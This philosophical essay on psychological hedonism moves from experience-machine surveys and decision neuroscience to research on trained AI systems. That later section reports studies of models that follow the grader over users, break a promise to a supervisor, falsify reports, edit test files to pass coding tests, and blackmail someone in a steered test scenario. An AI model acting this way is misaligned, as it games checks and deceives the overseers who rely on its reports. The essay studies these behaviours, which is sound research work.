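In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky (2007) recalls the futurist Greg Stock predicting that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace actual discovery. Yudkowsky told him that such pills were probably possible but that he wouldn't take them. Stock said they would be so much more fun that real research couldn't compete, and Yudkowsky replied that in that case he would make sure never to take them.

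His answer makes sense for a realistic agent, as described in the formal models. He judges the pill by what he wants now, so he has a reason to avoid it if he might enjoy it too much to go back. Stock's argument would persuade only someone who already wanted to have the most fun.

Yudkowsky accepts that people tend to do what makes them happy, but denies that happiness has to be their only reason. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if it is real and somebody takes joy in it, and he wouldn't value beautiful pictures on a screen in a closed room if nobody ever saw them. A machine with similar values would want real paperclips that somebody enjoyed, so it would reject imaginary ones and place no value on a warehouse of real ones that nobody would ever visit.

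In the comments on *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, one reader argued that happiness must be the final reason for any action "as a conceptual convention". That makes hedonism true by definition, which was Sidgwick's complaint about Mill. Another reader doubted that Stock's pill would work, because the mind would look for an accomplishment and find none. This may well be true, but the pill would then give less pleasure than Stock promised, which changes the example.

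### What the surveys asked

Yudkowsky described only himself, but several researchers have put similar choices to larger groups. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's question. He asked American undergraduates to imagine learning that their whole lives had been a simulation, because someone had connected them to a machine by mistake. They could stay connected and forget the conversation, or go back to their real lives. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, in this scenario De Brigard told some students nothing about their real lives, others that they were in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Each group had only 24 students, according to *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018).

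Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's original question to 79 first-year students of marketing and philosophy. About 80 others considered a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. This second group had to ignore the effects on Boris's family and friends and say "what is the best thing for Boris to do for himself".

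In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) gave 81 people online a changed version of the story, in which Boris would be equally happy either way. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick’s experience machine*, compared the machine with a pill that gives people pleasurable experiences. Weijers later asked 140 Americans online whether entering a machine permanently would be the best thing for themselves. Another 101 answered the same question after imagining that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines.

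| Survey | Choice | Share favouring the simulation or pill |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | Stay in the simulation or return to an unknown reality | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the simulation or return to prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the simulation or return to wealth in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, 2013 | Enter Nozick's machine | 16% |
| Weijers, 2013 | Boris enters a machine that is far more enjoyable than reality | 55% |
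| Rowland | Boris enters a machine that is exactly as enjoyable as reality | 10% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Enter the machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take the experience pill | 53% |
| Weijers, 2018 | Enter a machine permanently | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | The same, after family and friends have entered theirs | 68% |

Most of this research is about whether pleasure is the only thing that is good for us, and the majority's answer may matter to that debate. Psychological hedonism, however, is a claim about everyone, so a sizeable minority who knowingly turned down the more pleasant life would be enough to refute it.

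The wording of the question also matters. De Brigard asked people what they would choose, but the question about Boris is what is best for him. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* reports that some people who reject the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it. These people may think that the machine offers a better life but want something other than the best life for themselves, although researchers have taken the difference between their choice and their advice as a sign of bias.

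The same goes for an answer that Weijers received from some students, who said they couldn't plug in because they had responsibilities to others. Nozick had told readers to set such duties aside, so the answer misses the point of a question about a person's own good. But if someone really would give up a lifetime of bliss out of duty to others, they would have a motive that psychological hedonism rules out. Weijers's 2018 surveys also suggest such a motive. The machine promised enhanced versions of everyone's favourite people, yet many more respondents accepted it when their real family and friends were out of reach.

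### Keeping the life one has

De Brigard thought his students were showing status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, illustrates this bias with students who were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey. Only about 10% accepted an offer to swap. If they had simply wanted whichever gift they liked better, about half should have swapped.

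Status quo bias may also explain why people refuse Nozick's machine. When De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in a simulation, about half preferred to stay, even in the version where they could have been rich in Monaco. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* emphasises that only 13% chose reality, but that figure comes from the version where real life meant prison, so anyone who wanted a pleasant life would have stayed even without the bias. The other two versions are much better evidence of it.

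In Weijers's surveys, support for the machine was about 40 percentage points higher for Boris than in Nozick's original case. Choosing for a stranger accounted for 12 of those points and Boris's divided past for another 12. Weijers intended both changes to reduce status quo bias. The remaining 16 points came from removing other distractions. Status quo bias therefore probably explains some of the refusals, but many people refused even after Weijers had done a lot to remove it.

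Someone who keeps a familiar life when a more pleasant one is available isn't maximising their pleasure. Nebel argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that such a preference can be fully rational, because it may be reasonable to favour valuable things that already exist. People might then want to continue their own lives as an end in itself. A hedonist can reply that the bias is a fault in how people pursue pleasure, much as a risk-averse machine can give up paperclips without having any other goal. Status quo bias therefore weakens the inference that people value reality, but it doesn't show that they pursue pleasure.

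Rowland's survey avoids much of this difficulty by making the two lives equally pleasant. As in the earlier choice between port and doctored wormwood, a person who wanted only pleasure would have no preference. More than 90% of respondents chose reality for Boris. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland didn't let people answer that the lives were equally good. This is a flaw, but people with no preference should have split about evenly between the two options. Rowland also asked respondents to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference.

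Another problem with a choice between equally happy lives is that even a slight suspicion that reality matters is enough to decide it. We can't tell from Rowland's result whether people would give up a year of happiness for reality or only a minute. This helps defend the theory that only pleasure is good for us, because a sensible person might choose reality just in case that theory is wrong. It helps psychological hedonism less, since a person who chose reality for themselves for that reason would be acting on a concern for something besides pleasure.

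### Distrust, and choices nobody has to make

Some people refuse because they don't believe the machine would work. Among the students who turned down Nozick's machine in Weijers's survey, 34% gave reasons that ignored some part of the story, 10% imagined horrors that weren't in it, and 9% gave reasons such as that coming out every two years would be depressing. A hedonist could also give the last reason. Even if no student gave more than one of these answers, discarding them all leaves about 31 of the 66 who refused. Some of those gave no useful explanation, and people don't always know why they chose as they did.

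Hindriks and Douven's pill experiment is a better test of whether people refuse out of distrust. Besides the experience pill, they offered one that improves a person's overall functioning, and 89% were willing to take it, according to the BBC article *'Experience machines'* (2024). So a general dislike of pills can't explain why nearly half refused the experience pill. The experience pill is harder to compare with the experience machine, because it changes how people feel without making them believe in events that never happened. Some of those who accepted it may have wanted pleasure only if they could stay in touch with reality.

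All of these choices are imaginary. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to virtual worlds like Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment, but they can log out whenever they like and the other people they meet there are real. Mood may also affect what people would actually do. In Weijers's 2018 survey, people who had felt depressed more often during the past week were more likely to favour the machine, although he hadn't yet corrected for testing many influences at once.

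Basil Smith, another philosopher who has run such surveys, objects that people filling in a questionnaire can't put themselves in the position of someone who really faces the decision. One reply, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a calm respondent may judge more rationally. This is a fair defence if we want to know which life is better, but Smith's objection is stronger if we want to know what moves people, because the feelings a questionnaire leaves out may be the ones that would decide their choice.

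### When the thought of plugging in is unpleasant

A hedonist can accept that people would refuse to enter the experience machine and say that they do so to avoid distress. In the simplest version, this distress is the horror a person might feel between deciding to plug in and entering the machine. But Nozick had already asked what a few moments of distress are compared with a lifetime of bliss. If the horror reduces pleasure by 50 units and the machine provides 10,000, someone who wants the most pleasure should still go in.

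Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, whose evolutionary argument against hedonism appeared in the previous section, suggested a better reply for the hedonist. *Altruism and hedonism* (2021), a course handout on their work, explains that deliberating is itself pleasant or painful. On this account, people choose to carry on with their real lives because the thought of abandoning them is much more painful. The 10,000 units are not part of the comparison because they are not part of how the person feels while deciding.

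This could well be true, but then the person is choosing the option that is more pleasant to think about, not the one that promises the most future pleasure. The pleasure-guided agent chooses in the same way. It turns down rewiring because the thought of a world without paperclips gives it no pleasure, although it would feel wonderful afterwards. The handout describes this as a hedonism of the present moment, which saves hedonism only by giving up a great deal. Anyone who believes that people aim at their own future pleasure would have to abandon that theory entirely.

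Pleasure might still be the aim if the person refuses to plug in to get immediate relief from the unpleasant thought of doing so. We could test this by offering a sedative that would make the thought of the machine bearable, and explaining that people who take it usually go on to plug in. Someone who wanted only immediate relief would accept the sedative, while someone like the pleasure-guided agent would decline because they would also dislike the thought that taking it would lead them to plug in. Nobody seems to have tried this, even as a survey question.

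Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, asks why the experience machine would distress us. If we cared only about our experiences, the prospect of a lifetime of excellent ones shouldn't upset us. The distress therefore suggests that we already want something else, as Butler argued about the pleasure of winning an election. The handout's alternative explanation is that we have learned from drugs and cakes that easy gratification doesn't last. Someone who has learned this might dislike the machine without already caring about reality.

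Silverstein defends hedonism as a theory of what is good for us. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire that makes us refuse to plug into the experience machine. On this account, we are much like the pleasure-trained agent, and we can still want real friends and real discoveries for their own sake.

### Feelings now and feelings later

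*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein et al., 2001) distinguishes anticipated emotions, which people expect to feel after a choice, from anticipatory emotions, which they feel while making it. A gambler who calculates how much he would regret losing is using an anticipated emotion, and he may be calm as he does so. If his stomach turns over as he puts down his chips, he is feeling an anticipatory emotion. The pleasure-seeking agent chooses by anticipated emotions, and the pleasure-guided agent chooses by anticipatory ones.

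The review *Risk as Feelings* collects cases in which the two kinds of feeling favour different choices. In one experiment, students agreed to tell a joke in front of their class the following week for a small payment. When the time came, many of the volunteers backed out, although neither the joke nor the payment had changed. Their fear had presumably grown as the moment approached. This also gives us some reason to distrust what people say about the experience machine when they aren't about to be connected to it. But a hedonist could say that the students had simply come to expect more embarrassment.

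Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, obtained a result that is harder to explain by forecasts. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. People typically offered $1 to avoid a 1% chance and $18 to avoid a 99% chance, roughly in line with the expected loss. Other people would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a short, painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. If they had multiplied the expected pain by its probability, the second price should have been far higher than the first. They seem to have responded to the thought of a shock, which is about as unpleasant when the shock is unlikely as when it is likely.

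These people therefore resembled a pleasure-guided agent with a faulty feeling that hardly changes with the odds. But this shows only how they chose, not what they ultimately cared about. They were trying to avoid pain, so a hedonist can say they ultimately cared about pain. However, a parent may feel the same kind of dread at a small risk to a child, and that dread is about the child rather than the parent's own pain.

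### Pleasure as a common currency

The physiologist Michel Cabanac thought that pleasure lets the brain compare things as different as warmth and rest. In an experiment he published with Jacques LeBlanc in 1983, lightly dressed volunteers walked on a treadmill at various slopes and room temperatures and rated how pleasant or unpleasant the temperature and the effort felt. In other sessions, the experimenters fixed either the slope or the temperature and let the volunteers adjust the other. The volunteers tended to choose the combinations for which their two ratings added up to the most pleasure or the least discomfort.

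Cabanac also paid people to hold a painful position, sitting against a wall without a chair. They generally held it longer when he paid more, so they were somehow weighing money against pain. He took this as further evidence for the view he set out in *Pleasure: The Common Currency* (1992).

The treadmill experiment is good evidence that people can trade one bodily comfort against another on a single scale. But only comfort was at stake, so the volunteers had no reason to choose anything except the most pleasant combination. The four agents were in a similar position when they all built the same factory. Researchers could learn more by offering to donate to a stranger for each minute a volunteer spent at an uncomfortable setting, and telling the volunteer nothing about the donation afterwards. Even if the volunteers accepted the discomfort, Cabanac could say that the thought of helping had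 pleased them more. If he were right, they would have compared the options by pleasure, but it would still be an open question whether they wanted to help the stranger.

The wall experiment has another weakness. It shows that people can compare money with pain, but a brain could do this with a signal that isn't felt, such as the one Byrnes calls valence.

### Gut feelings at the card table

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed that bodily feelings guide decisions by marking options as good or bad. These "somatic markers" are reactions, such as a tightening stomach or sweating palms, that the brain has learned to associate with similar past situations. Weijers gives a similar account of gut feelings about the experience machine, in which the brain matches a new situation to old experiences and produces a feeling before the person has worked out why. If so, people may be reacting to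 hospital equipment or drug addiction when they think about Nozick's perfectly safe machine.

The main evidence for somatic markers comes from a card game that Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced in 1994. Players draw from four decks to win play money. Two decks pay $100 a card but carry such large penalties that players lose an average of $250 over ten cards. The other two pay $50 a card but carry smaller penalties, so players gain an average of $250 over ten cards. Healthy players gradually moved to the winning decks. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, kept returning to the losing decks.

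In 1997 the same group measured how much players sweated. Healthy players began to sweat more when they were about to reach for a bad deck, even before they could explain what was wrong with it. The patients showed no such reaction. Some of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them. This looks like direct evidence that people choose by a feeling at the moment of choice, and that knowing which option is better is not enough to make them pick it.

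Later experiments have weakened the case. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) questioned players more carefully and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they started choosing well, so the feeling may not have come first. Ian Tomb and colleagues (2002) rearranged the decks so that the good ones had the larger wins and losses. Players then sweated more before choosing the good decks but still chose them, so the sweating may have reflected the size of the stakes rather than a warning. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) changed the order of the cards so that the bad decks no longer began with a run of wins, and patients with the same kind of brain damage did about as well as healthy people. Such patients may have done badly in the original task because they had trouble abandoning a first impression.

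Heims, Critchley and colleagues (2004) ran the most direct test, studying people with a disease that prevents the body from producing its normal signs of arousal. These people played the card game well. Damasio's theory is consistent with this result because it allows the brain to imitate a bodily reaction without involving the body, but that makes the theory much harder to test. The evidence still makes it likely that feelings affect many decisions, but it does not show that people need them to choose well. A player who can choose well without them is more like the calculating agent.

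Even if Damasio were entirely right, the players' sweating would show only how they avoided the bad decks, not what they hoped to gain by avoiding them. They might have wanted to win the game or to enjoy winning it, and the experiment can't distinguish these motives because winning and enjoying it always came together.

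## Evidence from trained AI systems

The card game couldn't separate the wish to win from the wish to enjoy winning. Researchers can often separate such motives in an AI system by changing what it believes about its reward, or altering one of its internal states, and then running it again with everything else the same.

### How reward changes a network

Most systems trained by reinforcement learning are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called parameters. In the simplest methods, training repeats four steps:

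1. The network takes in a description of its situation and computes a probability for each possible action.
2. The training program picks an action at random according to those probabilities.
3. A grader, which may be a person or another program, scores the result. This score is the reward.
4. The training program adjusts the parameters slightly, so that actions with high scores become more likely in similar situations.

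A network with a single parameter, θ, can illustrate the arithmetic of training by reward. The network makes a paperclip with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise makes a drawing pin. It receives a reward of 1 for a paperclip and 0 for a drawing pin. θ starts at 0, so p is 50%. After each paperclip, a standard training rule with a step size of 1 adds reward × (1 − p) to θ. This raises θ to 0.5 and p to 62% after the first paperclip, and θ to 0.88 and p to 71% after the second.

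The reward appears in the rule that changes θ but not in the formula for p. The network doesn't take the reward as an input and needn't contain anything that represents it. If we deleted the grader now, the network would still make paperclips 71% of the time.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, and that this thinking is usually about something other than reward. For example, a person who enjoys a pizza with friends becomes more likely to repeat the thoughts that led them to it, such as that the pizza shop is nearby. If they had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would grow stronger, and they would become a little more interested in reward for its own sake.

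Turner also imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot later learns that if it pressed the button, this would train it to press the button again. If it cares about rubbish, it leaves the button alone, as the realistic agent in the formal models would.

Turner argues that even if training selects whichever network gets the most reward, that network need not seek reward, just as evolution selected our ancestors for spreading their genes, yet few people make that their aim. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours robots that seek reward, the goal or red things.

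Turner's robot is trained by reward, much as an agent could be trained by pleasure, but it feels no pleasure. Turner accepts that some people care about reward itself. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. This is a sizeable concession because he also thinks people are probably reinforcement learners. He expects trained agents to care about reward too, but only as a weaker, secondary goal.

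Critics have questioned how many systems the argument covers. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong, reports that the writer gwern argued that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do aim at reward. This is clearly right about a program that, like Everitt and Hutter's reward agent, predicts the reward from each plan and picks the plan with the highest. Turner restricts the essay to simpler methods like the four steps above, and agrees that AIXI seeks reward.

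Language models raise a different difficulty because, before their reinforcement learning begins, they have already been trained on a great deal of text about reward, graders and AI systems that cheat. If a model sometimes reasons about what the grader will score highly, and this helps it score well, then by Turner's own argument training will strengthen that reasoning. Turner admitted in 2022 that he had not analysed this case, and has since accepted that it makes reward-seeking more likely. Experiments are needed to find out whether it happens.

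### Models that follow the grader

A model whose goal is to do what users ask and a model whose goal is the grader's approval behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users ask for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. Both copies then did ordinary coding tasks. If each copy adopts the style that the grader prefers in its documents, the model is following the grader's preferences rather than the users'.

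The researchers didn't state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise the test and do what it thought the testers wanted. The documents also never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no such behaviour to imitate.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified which of the three each version was trained to please. However, the version trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already did.

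They then tested four snapshots from the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, all without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew as training went on. The results changed much less when the conflict in the documents was between users and leadership, or between either group and a fictional EU law.

In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

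| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 24% | 40% |
| Late in training | 9% | 87% |

The late snapshot's honesty also varied with the grader in a second task, which involved falsifying reports. Training that leads a model to cheat seems to strengthen this tendency to adapt to the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b that learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. Changing what this copy believed about the grader shifted its coding style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

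This is good evidence that training by reward can make a model care about what gets rewarded, though it comes from a single production run. It doesn't show that the grader's approval is the model's terminal goal. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might seek approval to avoid modification and so protect some other goal, and that their measure would give the same result. The paperclip maximiser that rewrites itself to reassure its programmers has a similar motive.

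These experiments also don't quite test Turner's claim. For Turner, a reward optimiser reliably prefers reward to a finished task when it can have only one. In the coding tests, the program works equally well in either style, so the model can follow the grader and still finish the task. The promise experiment comes closer, because the late snapshot usually left its task unfinished when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. But it was also keeping a promise, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that their documents made honesty more prominent in general, so approval may not have been its only reason. In one clearer transcript, a user asked for an odd number, hidden text indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and a late snapshot gave an even number. However, Højmark and colleagues chose that transcript as an illustration. On tests designed to bring out such behaviour, the early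 and late snapshots aimed their final action at the grader in about 40% of transcripts, which is frequent but not reliable.

Approval is also different from the number that records it. A student can want a teacher's good opinion without caring about the written mark. Similarly, a model that follows its grader is pursuing something outside itself. It would be closer to the pleasure-seeking agent only if its goal were a state of its own.

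### Which number would be the pleasure?

The obvious candidate is reward, but Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, separate two things that we might call feeling good. They treat reward as the counterpart of pleasure, and define happiness as the amount by which things turn out better than the agent expected:

happiness = r + γV(new) − V(old)

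Here r is the reward the agent has just received, V(old) is its previous estimate of all the reward to come, V(new) is its current estimate, and γ discounts later rewards, as before. Researchers call this quantity the temporal-difference error, which many learning programs use to correct their estimates.

In one of their examples, Mary gets a free drink on a plane just as the crew announce that the engines have failed. Suppose the drink gives her a reward of 1, her expected future reward falls from 10 to 2, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Her happiness is then 1 + 0.9 × 2 − 10 = −7.2, although her reward is positive.

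The two also differ when rewards are high and predictable. An agent that gets a reward of 2 at every step, with γ at 0.5, correctly values its future at 4. Its happiness is 2 + 0.5 × 4 − 4, which is zero, however long the rewards continue. Daswani and Leike prove that expected happiness is zero for any agent that knows its world.

Their definition is a proposal, and it did slightly worse than reward alone when they tested it. In a phone game with over 17,000 players, it correlated with players' reported happiness at 0.56 on average, compared with 0.59 for reward alone. They also set aside whether any of these quantities is felt.

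The definition is still useful here because a learning program can contain several pleasure-like numbers with different functions. An estimate of future reward can select an action, as pleasure does in the pleasure-guided agent, while the temporal-difference error trains the estimates, as pleasure does in the pleasure-trained agent. Neither has to be the quantity the program is trying to maximise. If an agent did try to maximise its happiness in this sense, it could set its expectations so low that every outcome exceeded them, but it would then have no reason to act sensibly. Daswani and Leike conclude that such an agent is no longer a reinforcement learner.

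Most language models in use contain no reward values, because reward is part of the program that trained them. Researchers looking for a counterpart of pleasure in these models therefore have to study their choices or their internal activity. No experiment has shown that a language model feels pleasure, but experiments can test whether something that resembles pleasure affects its choices.

### Pleasure and pain in a prompt

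In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) had nine language models play a game. Each model picked 1, 2 or 3, received that many points, and was told to get as many as possible. In one version, the researchers told the models that picking 3 would also cause a momentary pain, and in another that picking 2 would bring a momentary pleasure. They varied the stated intensity and ran each prompt 50 times. When the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, every model picked 3 every time.

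When taking points meant accepting pain, rated on a ten-point scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly took the points if the pain was mild and gave them up if it was severe. GPT-4o and Command R+ also gave up a point for enough pleasure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never did. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up points to avoid even the slightest pain, but did not give them up for even the greatest pleasure.

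The prompt promises pleasure but the experiment doesn't deliver any, so a model that gives up a point for it may only seem to choose as the pleasure-seeking agent does. Keeling and colleagues suggest that models may represent how strongly pleasure motivates people and use this to imitate human choices without being motivated themselves. A novelist can similarly work out which bribe a character would accept without wanting the money. Safety training may explain some of the caution about pain, since Claude 3 Opus sometimes refused to play and objected to self-harm. Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but accepted "excruciating" pain, which suggests it was responding to the wording.

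Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, examined the internal activity of one model, Gemma-2-9B, as it played. They could tell the pain prompts from the pleasure prompts by the activity in its first layers. This isn't impressive by itself, because counting the words in a prompt also distinguished them fairly well. They then steered the model by adding the average difference between the two kinds of activity to a later layer. This shifted the model's preference between 2 and 3, and stronger steering shifted it further.

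The model's choice therefore depends on something that overlaps with the difference between pleasure and pain, but it might not be pleasure. The pleasure prompts always singled out 2 and the pain prompts 3, so the steering may partly have reflected which number the prompt had mentioned.

### Representations of emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short stories about characters feeling 171 different emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity while it read the stories about that emotion, then subtracted its average for the other stories. They called the result an emotion vector. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a critical review of such research, the main dimension along which the vectors differed correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg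 and Gross, 2026) explains that the Anthropic researchers claim Claude has states that function like emotions, but do not claim that it feels them.

The vectors affect what the model does. When the researchers steered it towards desperation, it became more likely to cheat on tasks and, in a test scenario, to blackmail someone who stood in its way. But steering it towards either happiness or sadness made blackmail less likely. If pleasantness determined the model's actions, we would expect happiness and sadness to have opposite effects.

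It is also unclear whose emotions these are, because the model uses the same vectors for its own replies, the user and characters in a story. Williams argues that pleasure has to belong to the one who has it, and that these representations seem to lack this ownership. The pleasure-guided agent chooses by its own pleasure, so a vector that also represents a fictional character's pleasure doesn't obviously play the same role.

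*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) offers a rival explanation, in which the vectors are imperfect stand-ins for the model's representation of its situation. The vectors and that representation overlap because people describe situations in emotional language. If so, the desperation vector might partly represent having run out of good options, and steering with it would change the model's behaviour because of that overlap.

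Han and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to find its way through a maze described in text, where one emoji marked tiles with a reward and another marked tiles with a penalty. Reaching the two kinds of tile produced nearly opposite patterns inside the model. The same patterns tracked whether it was succeeding at unrelated tasks, such as maths problems. Steering towards the penalty pattern made it express doubt about its answers, retrace its reasoning and refuse requests more often. The effects appeared even in a copy that had never seen the maze, so the training had apparently connected the tiles to a distinction between success and failure already present in the model.

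The patterns seem to register how well things are going. A chess player can know she is losing without being upset or knowing which piece to move. Williams points out that Han and colleagues found no separate value for each option, which the model would need to compare them. They also did not test whether the model tries to produce the reward pattern. On present evidence, the model neither uses the pattern to choose between options nor pursues it as a goal.

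Gilg and colleagues (2026) came closer to finding a selector. They let models choose between tasks and found a pattern that tracked how much a model preferred each one. Strengthening the pattern could make a model choose a task it would otherwise have turned down. Pleasure has the same role in nshepperd's program. However, Williams notes that removing the pattern left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged, so it is at most part of the mechanism. Steering also had no effect in a larger model. Even a selector needn't be pleasure, as nshepperd's colour machine shows.

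### Choosing a state, or choosing because of it

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, studied how a pleasant or unpleasant state affects a later choice. They use "valence" to mean how positive or negative a state is, whereas Byrnes uses it for a particular brain signal. They had a model write several short passages about visits to two zones with meaningless names. They then had it reread the passages, and steered it towards a positive or negative state only while it processed those about one zone. Afterwards, they switched the steering off and asked the model where it would like to continue.

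The text was the same in every condition, and only the intermediate results the model had stored while rereading differed. Positive steering still made the model more likely to choose the steered zone, negative steering made it less likely, and stronger steering had a larger effect. Random patterns of the same strength had a much smaller effect. The steering effect was robust in five of the seven models. In the one model tracked through training, it was nearly absent at first and appeared mainly when developers trained the model on pairs of answers to favour the better one.

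Steering passages that described visits by someone called Maya changed the model's own choice of zone about as much as steering passages that described its own visits, with a ratio between 0.99 and 1.08 in the three models tested. The steering also changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the state mainly becomes a value of the zone, available to anyone who is choosing. That makes it a label that helps to select an option, like nshepperd's brightness. These results give no sign that the model picks the zone in order to have the state again, even though it seems to behave like an animal that returns to a place where it once felt good.

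To find out whether a state is a goal for a model, we have to see whether the model acts to reach it. Williams complains that the studies by Sofroniew, Han and others never tested whether models act to change their own states, as a person takes a painkiller for a headache. Berg and Kaiser ran a test of this kind on one model, OLMo-2-32B. They steered the model without telling it what the steering did, then gave it one tool that would bring the steering back and another that would remove it.

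The model showed little tendency to seek positive states. It gave itself the strongest positive steering at the first opportunity in 13.5% of conversations, compared with 10% when it had experienced no steering. That difference could easily be due to chance. A pleasure-seeking agent that had learned what the tool did should have used it far more often, just as it would accept being rewired.

The model removed strong negative steering on about 35% of turns and weaker negative steering on about 21%, compared with 4–5% for positive steering and about 7% for random steering. It sometimes removed the steering while denying that it had any experiences. Berg and Kaiser compare this to an animal's efforts to escape a bad state, but leave open whether the model experiences anything.

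This result is the best evidence so far that a language model treats one of its own states as something to avoid. But the model was already being steered when it removed the steering, so it didn't have to foresee a bad state and prevent it. It also had to report on each turn how things were going. If the steering made it write that things were going badly, resetting the system would be a sensible repair whether or not the state mattered to the model.

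In a stricter test, experimenters would explain the negative steering in advance, make clear that it wouldn't harm the model's work, and let the model give something up to prevent it, such as points in a game. A model that wanted to avoid the state for its own sake would give up the points, while one that only wanted to do its work well would keep them. The experimenters could rule out the kind of imitation Keeling and colleagues describe by giving the steering a neutral name and letting the model learn what it was like only by undergoing it.
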